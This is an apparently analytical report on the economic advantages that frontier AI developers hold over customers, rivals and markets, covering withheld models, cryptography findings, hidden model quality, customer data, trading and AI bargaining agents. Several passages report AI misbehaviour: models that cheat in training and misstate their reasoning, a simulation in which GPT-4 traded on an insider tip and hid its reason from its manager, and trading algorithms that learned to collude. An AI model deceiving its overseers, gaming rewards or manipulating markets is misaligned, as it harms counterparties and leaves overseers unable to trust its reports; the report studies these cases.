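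The gap between internal and public models is mainly a capability asymmetry, because customers can know all about a stronger model and still be unable to do what it does. Where the dates are known, the gap has lasted from weeks to a few months. A developer with an unreleased model is like a toolmaker that keeps its best machine for its own workshop, since the model can do useful work in many fields as soon as its training ends. Ordinary trade secrecy produces a similar gap, as a carmaker may test a prototype for years before anyone can buy it, but the prototype earns nothing until then.

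### Why developers hold models back

The most concrete safety reason for giving defenders the model first is that attackers could use its hacking skills too. A software company needs time to write a fix and its customers need time to install it, while an attacker with the same model could start immediately. Epoch AI expects that if Mythos-level skills were widely available, people would have to fix software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

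Developers sometimes withhold one ability and release the rest. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in the company's own safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI said Astra had reached that threshold for hacking. It decided to release the model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The government can also prompt a delay, as when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, on security grounds, according to Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*.

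Another reason is that developers may not be able to control their most capable models. Mills's sources describe models that get high scores in training by cheating, and that hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it. If a developer sold such a model, it would be used in far more places than the developer could monitor. But the difficulty of controlling the model is also a reason not to use it inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some of the sources think companies should stop training new models altogether.

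Staff at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Under one option, outsiders could buy products built on those models, in fields such as business software and science, but could not access the models directly. This might reduce misuse, but it could also make a lead of a few months permanent, and independent testers might be able to examine only the products.

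People were already suspicious of developers' motives for withholding models in February 2019, when OpenAI declined to release GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that some researchers thought the decision wise and others dismissed it, and adds that Mythos Preview came with much better evidence of danger. A developer can have a good safety reason for withholding a model and still benefit from doing so. The public evidence supports Anthropic's caution about exploits, and while the caution lasted Anthropic had a tool that most of its customers and rivals lacked.

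### Discoveries that others learn of later

A developer can keep a discovery secret even after releasing the model that made it. The clearest cases are in cryptography. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results found by unreleased Claude models on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that cryptographers hope will withstand future quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the results only slightly weaken the mathematics behind two encryption standards.

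The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why making the problem bigger adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. In simplified form, the number of steps grows like n^(log₂ n), where n measures the size of the problem, rather than like 2^n. Going from n = 1,024 to n = 2,048 multiplies 2^n by a number with more than 300 digits, but it multiplies n^(log₂ n) by only 2^21, or about two million.

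But the American standards keep n at 256 and increase security in another way. The group estimates that breaking even the weakest versions of these standards with this attack would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, so nobody could use it to read a message.

Several members of the group saw the results on November 16, two weeks before publication, and Anthropic had them even earlier. Meanwhile, others picked up hints from vague social media posts by employees and researchers who said they had seen the findings, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*. Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026) attributes a rise of almost 16 percent in Anthropic's shares on November 30 to rumours that began before the papers appeared.

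Separate, more serious findings concern cryptography now in use, and most of the details are still secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported these to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Three days earlier, US officials had announced that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster transition, according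 to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

| Who learned | Lattice results | Weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developers | Before November 16 | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| Selected outsiders | Several cryptographers, on November 16 | The US government, "promptly" after the discovery |
| Everyone else | November 30, with full papers | December 2, but only that the weaknesses exist |

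Secrecy is strongly justified here, because publishing the methods now would help attackers against systems that nobody has yet replaced. But it puts other organizations at a disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what they found, and now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. A hospital or a bank has only general advice to hurry, so it has to rely on the two companies and the government when deciding which systems to replace first.

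A discovery of this kind begins as a capability asymmetry and becomes an information asymmetry. An internal model found the lattice attack, but the review group could assess it within two weeks, with some help from AI models in estimating its cost. Publication therefore closes most of the gap quickly. Without publication, the gap lasts until someone else makes the same discovery. That may not take long among the leading developers, since both companies found weaknesses within the same few months, though the joint statement does not specify whether they found the same ones.

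Developers also learn from attempts that fail. Anthropic said it had found no better quantum attack on "unstructured" lattice systems, which are less efficient but may give attackers fewer openings. The Cryptography Incident Review Group considers this, along with some supporting theoretical results, meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. How much a failed attack proves depends on how much effort went into it, which only the developer knows. The group therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort went into attacking each one.

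None of this secrecy is unusual. Oil companies keep their geological surveys private, and security researchers routinely tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public. But a general-purpose model might produce valuable secrets in any field its owner chooses, whereas a geological survey covers only one piece of ground.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

Unlike a used car, a model is something a customer can try before paying much for it. But a trial reveals little about mistakes that the customer cannot recognise. People usually ask a factual question because they do not know the answer, so they cannot tell a confident guess from knowledge. Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Medical treatment and car repairs are the standard examples.

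Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test that calculates how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. In November 2026 the firm's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In October the rate was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, although the models did not all run at the same level of effort.

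Suppose models A and B each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, A answers 59 percent incorrectly and B 4 percent, and each declines to answer the others. About 28 percent of A's answers are then wrong (about 24 answers), compared with under 3 percent of B's (fewer than two). A buyer who counted only correct answers would think the two models equally good.

Developers know much more about their products than such tests reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of that knowledge they publish. The index has 100 indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its distribution and use. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered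 the information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall comes from the researchers changing the indicators and adding companies in 2025, and part from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

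None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions will score higher than its abilities warrant, and only the developer can check the training data directly. Companies published many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests.

Autor's full-disclosure principle implies that good developers should reveal what they know. Something like this may be happening among companies that sell mainly to businesses, since they scored considerably higher on the index. The pressure to disclose looks weak elsewhere. Disclosing training details also helps rivals, which disclosing Autor's certificate does not. The index awards points for openness regardless of model quality, so a buyer who cares mostly about capability can ignore the score. Wan and colleagues do not expect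 market forces to improve disclosure on many of the weakest topics. A few laws now require some of this disclosure.

Customers pay extra for closed models, which they would not do if they could not tell good models from bad at all. The market for models therefore does not resemble Akerlof's market for lemons, where buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. Independent testing has probably helped customers judge models, but so have free trials, repeat purchases and the fact that programmers can run the code a model writes to see whether it works. Nobody seems to have separated these effects, so customers' ability to judge models cannot be attributed to testing alone.

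A milder version of the problem is more plausible. If buyers can see benchmark scores but not rare errors, a developer earns more by raising the scores than by removing the errors, so it will spend too little on removing them. Testing protects quality only in the areas it covers, and even there, customers may not get the model that was tested. Quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely, makes the model cheaper to run but sometimes lowers its quality, and one indicator in the index covers whether companies disclose it.

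Investors have also lacked information about frontier developers. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, complained that OpenAI and Anthropic could raise vast sums without the financial filings that listed companies must make. Anthropic has since listed its shares on Nasdaq. Investors should now learn more about its finances, but perhaps not about its models, since Strauss and O'Reilly thought listed companies offered only platitudes about AI risk.

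When a model's quality is hidden, it is mostly because the developer knows more than outsiders do. Ordinary trade secrecy has always produced this kind of information asymmetry. Carmakers know their defect rates, and food companies guard their recipes. How long the asymmetry lasts depends on the fact in question. Soon after a model's release, testers can measure how often it guesses, but they may never learn what data went into it. The developer's advantage is also limited, because a customer may find out before the developer how well the model does that customer's work.

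### What customers reveal

When a customer uses a model on a provider's servers, those servers receive each request and normally have to process it in readable form. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not have to share its requests. For everyone else, the contract and account settings determine how long the provider may keep a request, who may read it and whether it may be used for training. Providers often have different terms for consumers and businesses. A provider that promises not to train on requests may still be allowed to store them for a while to look for misuse.

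Many customers cannot easily find out which terms apply to them. *Two-thirds of AI companies fail to clearly explain what happens* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a study of what companies tell customers about the use of their data. By counting requests, a provider can also see which industries are taking up AI and which products built on its models are growing, without reading individual conversations. Some of that information could be useful to a trader. Wan and colleagues found that usage was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

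A dispute over a famous proof shows how hard it is to establish what a provider has learned from a customer. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics is to determine whether their solutions can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to this problem. It came from an unreleased model more powerful than Astra, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to prove that speeds in the fluid can become infinite under a smooth outside force.

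The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before. OpenAI denies seeing the unpublished work and says Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) report both positions.

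A computer has checked the proof, so it is correct, but the check does not show where the idea came from. OpenAI's staff may have heard about the method from other mathematicians, the prompts may somehow have reached the people or agents working on the problem, or the model may have found the method on its own. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the access logs for Buckmaster's account, the dates and contents of the training data, and OpenAI's instructions to its agents. Only OpenAI has these records, and even complete records might not show whether its staff heard about the method in conversation, for example at a conference.

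OpenAI's denial could well be true. Developers usually finish collecting training data some time before they use a model, so recent prompts would have reached it only if a person or system had passed them on. Mathematicians also often arrive at the same idea independently. Buckmaster has an interest in the credit, and Alpöge works for OpenAI's rival. In November the two released a stronger result, a proof that the equations can break down with no outside force. This makes their claim to have had a powerful approach more credible, but it is not evidence that OpenAI saw their work. Even an innocent provider can hardly prove that nobody looked without opening its records to someone.

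In this kind of asymmetry, the customer supplies the information, and the provider's capability determines how much the provider can learn from it. Searching millions of prompts for one valuable idea would once have cost more than the idea was worth. A model could now do it cheaply, although no public evidence establishes that OpenAI did. An unpublished idea keeps its value until the customer publishes it or someone else thinks of it, while usage statistics stay useful as long as new requests arrive.

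This gap comes from access to customers' secrets rather than the developer's own, so model providers are more like banks, law firms and email providers. A lawyer who exploits a client's secret risks losing the right to practise, whereas a model provider's obligations come mainly from its contracts and from general privacy and trade-secret law. A customer that wants more protection can run an open-weight model and accept that it lags behind frontier models.

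## Could an AI developer profit from its lead in financial markets?

A developer with an unreleased model or an unpublished discovery could make money from it in financial markets without selling anything to a customer. It could trade just before announcing something that will move share prices, use its best models to forecast prices better than other traders, or manipulate prices through deception or coordinated orders.

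There is no documented case of a frontier developer manipulating a financial market, and no leading American developer is publicly known to trade for profit with its unreleased models. The evidence so far consists of bets by individual employees, tests of public models, and simulations.

### Trading ahead of an announcement

AI announcements can move the shares of companies that had no part in them. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, or nearly $600 billion, as investors worried that DeepSeek's cheap R1 model would reduce demand for chips. A trader who had shorted $100 million of Nvidia stock the day before would have made about $17 million. In early February 2026, shares in Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell by more than a tenth in one day after Anthropic added tools for legal work to its Claude Cowork assistant.

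But a developer that knows about a release in advance may still not know how investors will react. DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, a week before Nvidia's shares fell, so someone who knew only the release date could easily have closed a bet against Nvidia too early. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer, so one group already contains a model developer and a trading business. No public evidence links High-Flyer to trades on the R1 release.

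The documented cases involve employees and prediction markets, sites where people bet on events such as the date of a product launch. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on such markets, according to a February 2026 WIRED report that Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes at length. OpenAI did not name the employee or disclose the bets.

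Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, thinks the practice is much more common. It flagged 77 bets on OpenAI-related events from 60 accounts as suspicious. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Because the firm looked for new accounts and large bets, it probably also flagged some outsiders who were just lucky. Luck is unlikely to explain the bets from the 13 accounts, but those accounts could have belonged to outsiders who had heard a rumour.

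In May 2026, American prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering over bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that the engineer risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million, using data from an internal tool marked confidential. No court had ruled on the allegations when the charges became public. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the data as search trends, so the case has little to do with Google's lead in AI. OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports that Google said the tool was open to all its employees.

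Polymarket's chief executive argued in 2025 that the site gives people a financial reason to reveal what they know, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Insiders' bets make the odds more accurate, but insiders take their profits from the people who bet against them.

### Whose secret is it?

US insider-trading law rests largely on a general ban on fraud, so a trader usually breaks it only by deceiving someone to whom they owe a duty. A company's directors may not trade its shares on important secret information, because they owe a duty to its shareholders. The Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) that people also may not trade on information they have misappropriated from its source. The charges against the Google engineer follow this reasoning, since they rest on duties owed to an employer.

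A developer could bet against a software company's shares and then release a competing product. The developer would be trading on its own secret, which it hasn't taken from anyone. The trade is therefore probably legal in the United States unless a contract or a special rule forbids it, although an employee who made the same trade for personal profit could go to prison.

Trading on a customer's secret would be much riskier. If a bank typed its merger plans into a chatbot and the provider traded on them, the provider would be using the bank's information. A confidentiality promise in the contract could create the duty that American law requires for insider trading liability, although courts might disagree about which promises count.

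The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation is broader because it focuses on the nature of the information. It defines inside information as precise, non-public information that relates directly or indirectly to a company or its securities and would probably affect prices significantly if it came out. People who have such information through their work may not trade on it, whether or not they deceived anyone. A developer's secret launch date could meet this definition if the launch would clearly hurt a particular listed company.

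Neither system forbids trading on superior analysis. An investor who infers from satellite photographs that a retailer's car parks are empty may trade on that conclusion, and so may an AI developer whose model analyses every public filing better than anyone else. Insider-trading law therefore covers some information asymmetries but does little about capability asymmetries.

### What a forecasting lead is worth

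*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) provides the standard model of how much a trader can earn from superior knowledge. In the model, three kinds of people trade a share. An informed trader knows what the share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, for instance because they need cash. Market makers set the price and take the other side of everyone's orders, but they see only the total, so they can't tell the informed trader's orders from the noise traders'.

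Suppose the share trades at $100 and its true value, v, has a standard deviation of $10 around that price. The noise traders' combined order, u, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 100,000 shares. Trading then works as follows:

1. The informed trader sees v and orders x shares. The noise traders order u shares, where a negative number means selling.
2. The market makers see x + u and set the price at 100 + λ(x + u), where λ is the amount by which each extra share ordered moves the price.
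3. The informed trader expects to gain v − 100 − λx on each share, and so (v − 100 − λx)x in total. This is greatest when x = (v − 100)/2λ, an order that moves the price halfway to v on average.
4. The market makers know that the informed trader will do this, and competition among them drives their own expected profit to zero. This requires λ to be the standard deviation of the value divided by twice the standard deviation of the noise orders: 10/200,000, or $0.00005. An extra order of 20,000 shares moves the price by $1.

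If the share is really worth $110, the informed trader buys 100,000 shares at an average price of $105 and makes $500,000. If it is worth $120, the order and the gain per share both double, and the profit is $2 million. If it is worth $100, the trader makes nothing. The average profit over all possible values is half the standard deviation of the noise orders times the standard deviation of the value, or ½ × 100,000 × $10 = $500,000. Because the market makers break even, the noise traders lose this amount.

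No real forecaster sees v perfectly. If a forecast has a correlation of r with v, the predictable part of v has a standard deviation of r × $10, and the expected profit is r times what a perfect forecast would earn. The forecast must predict surprises that the price does not already reflect, so a trader earns nothing by predicting that a popular company will stay popular. In *Active Portfolio Management*, Grinold and Kahn count a correlation of 0.05 as good and 0.1 as great.

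| Correlation between forecast and value | Expected profit of the informed trader | Average cost to noise traders, per share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | $25,000 | $0.31 |
| 0.2 | $100,000 | $1.25 |
| 0.4 | $200,000 | $2.51 |
| 1 (perfect foresight) | $500,000 | $6.27 |

The last column shows the profit divided by the average size of the noise traders' order, which is about 80,000 shares, ignoring direction.

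A lead that lasts longer is worth more. Kyle also considers trading in many rounds, where the informed trader spreads the order across rounds so that the price reflects the private information only gradually. With continuous trading and the same total amount of noise, the expected profit is twice as large as in a single round.

Even modest forecasting skill could be lucrative if a developer applied it widely. At a correlation of 0.1, each trade in the example earns $50,000, so 80 such trades on each of 250 trading days would bring in $1 billion a year. Developers therefore have a non-trivial incentive to trade. Jane Street, one of the most successful trading firms, had net trading revenue of more than $20 billion in 2024, not far below the $25 billion of annualised revenue that OpenAI reportedly had in March 2026.

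### When the others stop trading

Up to this point the informed trader's profit is a transfer, and the trading also has a benefit. In Kyle's one-round model, half of the informed trader's knowledge ends up in the price, which helps companies and investors decide where to put money. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that some such advantage is unavoidable. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody would pay for research, and prices could not become accurate, so enough mispricing must remain to cover the cost of research.

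Waste begins when people who would have gained from trading give it up. Kyle's noise traders never do, because Kyle assumes that they trade whatever it costs them. Suppose instead that they are pension funds that gain $2 a share from rearranging their investments. When the informed trader's forecasts have a correlation of 0.2, trading costs the funds $1.25 a share and they continue. At 0.4 it costs them about $2.50, so they stop and forgo the $2 gain. If only some leave, λ rises because there is less noise to hide the informed orders, and those who remain pay more to trade an order of a given size. The market can then unravel in much the same way as Akerlof's.

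By this estimate, a small improvement on today's forecasters would not drive many people out of the market. Going from 0.05 to 0.1 would cost the pension funds another 31 cents a share. The withdrawal that Brunnermeier worries about would require a very large lead, or uninformed traders who gain very little from trading.

Competition from an AI developer may lead rival researchers to give up sooner. Suppose a hedge fund spends $60,000 on research into a share, which gives it a forecast with a correlation of 0.2 and a profit of $100,000. A developer produces the same forecast almost for free and trades on it too. Kyle's model, extended to two traders with the same forecast, gives each a profit of about $47,000, so the fund no longer covers its costs and closes its research department. Society saves the $60,000, but with only one informed trader left, the price reflects half of the forecast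 instead of two-thirds. If the developer later loses interest in the share, there may be nobody left studying it.

### Would competition erode the lead?

Trading firms already have large leads over ordinary investors, and markets still function. These firms compete with each other and pay for faster connections, better data and very skilled staff. They can also buy access to frontier models as soon as developers release them, so a developer's advantage over them is limited to what its internal models can do that public models cannot. The developer also starts with less trading data and less experience of managing risk.

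Kyle's model supports part of this reply. If four traders share a forecast that has a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome, they make $80,000 in total, or $20,000 each, compared with the $100,000 that one trader would make alone. The price then reflects four-fifths of the forecast. With three or four developers close together at the frontier, none could count on having a forecast to itself for long. But the traders' combined profit falls quite slowly as their number grows, so competition mostly divides the gains among the well informed and returns only a little to everyone else.

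By the same arithmetic, a developer that wanted to sell forecasts, or a model that produces them, would have a reason to restrict access. Nine traders with the same forecast make only $60,000 between them, so the developer could charge one hedge fund more than it could charge nine in total. But keeping a general-purpose model exclusive would mean giving up revenue from programmers, lawyers and other customers, so for most models exclusivity would probably be less profitable.

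Public tests do not show that AI models can beat financial markets. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of predictions about future events, the best model in October 2025 had an error score of 0.101 (lower is better), compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The institute projected from the trend in scores that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. Even a model that predicts elections and wars as well as a superforecaster may not beat the stock market, because share prices already combine the forecasts of many professionals.

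Real-money trading contests are even harder to interpret. In Alpha Arena, run by the research firm Nof1 in October and November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000. Two made a profit, and GPT-5 lost more than half its stake. The contest lasted under three weeks, which is far too short to separate skill from luck, and much stronger models have appeared since. A developer whose model did beat the market would also have strong reason to keep it secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no such model exists.

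People with expert knowledge of AI have made money by investing in it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which gained roughly 270 percent in the first five months of 2026, according to Hedgeweek. Fortune (2026) reports that the fund had grown to $45 billion through concentrated bets on companies that make memory chips or run data centres, but was struggling to survive by the end of July. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) report that it had to exit many positions and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American market regulator, has sent banks subpoenas about its trading. A subpoena is a demand for information and does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

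Kyle's model leaves out the kind of trouble the fund had, because its informed trader does not care about risk and can never run out of money. A real trader can be right about what a share is worth and still go bankrupt before the price reaches that value. Better AI models reduce this risk only if they also predict what other traders will do in the meantime.

### Moving prices by deception

A trader who misleads others can profit without having a better forecast. In spoofing, the trader places large orders and cancels them before anyone can accept. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and raise their own bids, and the spoofer sells to them. *Information and Learning in Markets* (Vives, 2009) reviews models in which an informed trader first trades in the wrong direction. Someone who knows that a share is worth more than its price might sell a few shares, wait for others to infer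 bad news, and then buy many more at a lower price. This works only if others are watching for clues about what the trader knows, so a developer with a reputation for excellent forecasts would be well placed to try it.

American law on market manipulation often makes intent part of the offence. Spoofing in futures markets means making a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it, and a ban on manipulating share prices covers trades meant to induce others to buy or sell. Some anti-fraud rules also cover recklessness. In 2015, the futures trader Michael Coscia became the first person criminally convicted of spoofing. The programmer who had built his software testified about how Coscia had asked for it to work.

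A learning system might discover spoofing without being asked to. If its owner had told it only to maximise profit, a jury would have no instruction to spoof as evidence. The system might even spoof after being told to obey the law. In a 2023 simulation by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, GPT-4 acted as a trader at an investment firm and received a tip about a merger. It had been told that its manager disapproved of insider trading, but in many runs it traded on the tip and then hid the real reason. The researchers had deliberately put the model under pressure to perform, so the result does not indicate how often this would happen at a real firm.

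The EU's regulation depends less on intent. It prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless traders can show that they had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice. An authority could therefore fine a firm for what its algorithm did without proving anyone's intent, though criminal penalties still require that proof.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

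Traders can also influence prices by all trading less aggressively on what they know. The price then adjusts less, and each of them makes more money. In Kyle's market, four traders with perfect foresight would make $400,000 in total if they competed and $500,000 if they acted as one. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether simple learning algorithms would learn to do this on their own.

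The simulated market is based on Kyle's. In each round, two or more informed traders know the value of a new asset that lasts only for that round. The market also includes noise traders, and investors who ignore short-term news and buy more when the price is low. The market maker considers its own inventory as well as the accuracy of the price, so prices are somewhat inefficient.

A separate algorithm controls each informed trader. It uses Q-learning, which means that it keeps a table of how much each possible order seems to be worth in each situation. The situation consists of the last round's price and value and the current value. After each round, the algorithm updates one entry:

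new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α determines how fast new experience replaces old in the algorithm's estimates, and ρ determines how much weight it gives to future profit. At first the algorithm often chooses orders at random, but over time it increasingly chooses the order with the highest estimated value. The algorithms cannot communicate and are given no information that they have rivals.

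The algorithms still earned higher profits than competition would allow, across a wide range of settings. When there was little noise and many investors ignored the news, the algorithms learned a strategy that worked like a threat. They traded gently as long as the last price had moved only moderately, and aggressively after a large move, which cut everyone's profits. An algorithm that traded aggressively before then would move the price and trigger this punishment. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

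When there was a lot of noise, an algorithm could not detect whether a rival or a noise trader had moved the price, so the threat stopped working. The algorithms then colluded by mistake, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose aggressive trading makes $10 on average and gentle trading $8, the algorithm has learned both figures correctly, and α is one half. (For simplicity, the algorithm ignores future profits.) One unlucky round of aggressive trading loses $10, and the estimate drops to zero. Gentle trading now has the higher estimate, so the algorithm stops trading aggressively and the error is never corrected. If a lucky round had made $30 instead, the estimate would have risen to $20, but the algorithm would have kept trading aggressively and later rounds would have corrected it. Only the pessimistic errors last, and because every algorithm makes them, they all trade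 gently and profit.

In both cases, more collusion made the market less liquid and prices less accurate, so the harm went beyond a transfer from one group of traders to another. Fewer informed traders also meant more collusion in both cases. More noise weakened collusion by threat but strengthened collusion by mistake.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. This is a fair point about blame, and probably about current law, but the other traders lose the same amount whatever one calls it. A more serious question is how far the results apply to real markets, since the algorithms were far simpler than a frontier model and all used the same settings. Dou and colleagues described an earlier version of the study, from March 2025, as a proof of concept.

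Collusion by mistake would also probably not survive a frontier developer's arrival. A trader with a better learning method would notice that aggressive trading is profitable and take profits from the others. The March version argues that traders would avoid starting such a race because everyone would end up with less. But that requires each firm to pass up an easy gain for the group's sake, which is hard to sustain if firms can secretly upgrade their software. One developer with a large lead would therefore be more likely to break up this kind of collusion than to cause it.

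The danger is greater if a developer supplies many traders with the same model. The March version compares this to a hub-and-spoke cartel, where competitors coordinate through a common supplier without talking to each other. The traders' algorithms would be more alike, which makes both kinds of collusion easier, although Dou and colleagues do not think this similarity is strictly necessary. The developer would not have to trade or even know what its customers were doing.

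### What financial regulators worry about

Financial regulators have paid more attention to shared models than to AI developers that trade. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, warned about dependence on a few AI suppliers and about firms with similar models trading in the same direction. In March 2025 IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, also listed supplier concentration as a risk in a report.

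The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also warned that models might collude or manipulate markets without their human managers intending or knowing it. The committee did not report that any model had done either.

An expert whom Fortune (2025) interviewed about the collusion study said that many regulators have been able to apply existing rules to AI, and that the SEC is developing its own AI tools to detect unusual trading. Such tools should help most with spoofing, which leaves a trail of cancelled orders. Collusion of the kind Dou and colleagues simulated is harder to detect, because each algorithm places ordinary orders and the only sign of collusion is that they all trade more cautiously than competing traders would. To recognise that, a regulator would need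 a good estimate of how the same algorithms would trade if they were competing. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think that regulators will need to better understand why algorithms collude before they can reliably detect or deter it.

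## What happens when one side of a deal has the stronger AI?

A trader with better forecasts profits from strangers, but most people deal directly with firms that use AI, as customers, suppliers or workers. Suppose a buyer values a machine at $100 and the seller can supply it for $60. A sale at any price in between creates $40 of gain, and two equally good bargainers will settle near $80. If the seller's AI infers the buyer's limit from the way the buyer writes, and the seller holds out for $98, the total gain is still $40, but $18 of it moves from the buyer to the seller. A worker who produces $100 of value an hour and would accept $60 is in the same position if the employer's AI works out that minimum.

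The transfer leads to waste when people change their behaviour to avoid it. If the buyer must spend $5 worth of time and travel before bargaining starts, the trip is worth making at a price of $80 but not at $98. A buyer who expects to pay $98 stays at home, and the two sides miss out on a combined gain of $35. The seller would gladly promise a price of $80 in advance, but the buyer may not believe it. The same loss occurs if the seller's AI is weak but buyers think it is strong.

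Bargainers can also waste money trying to match each other's agents. Suppose a better agent costs $8, and having a better agent than the other side raises a bargainer's share of the $40 from $20 to $30. If neither side upgrades, each gets $20. If only one upgrades, it keeps $22 after paying for the agent, and the other gets $10. The other side can raise that to $12 by upgrading too. Both therefore upgrade, and each ends up with $12 because they have spent $16 in total without either gaining an advantage. Hadfield and Koh describe a variant in which people choose how eager their agents are to reach agreement. A stubborn agent gets good terms from an ordinary one, but two stubborn agents may never agree.

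### Experiments with unequal agents

The most realistic test so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then traded for them without human involvement. Each employee had $100 to spend. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one all-Opus run was binding. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual items.

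For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large given that the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the owner and $38 when Haiku did.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. People might pay more attention when buying a car with their own savings than when trading trinkets with colleagues.

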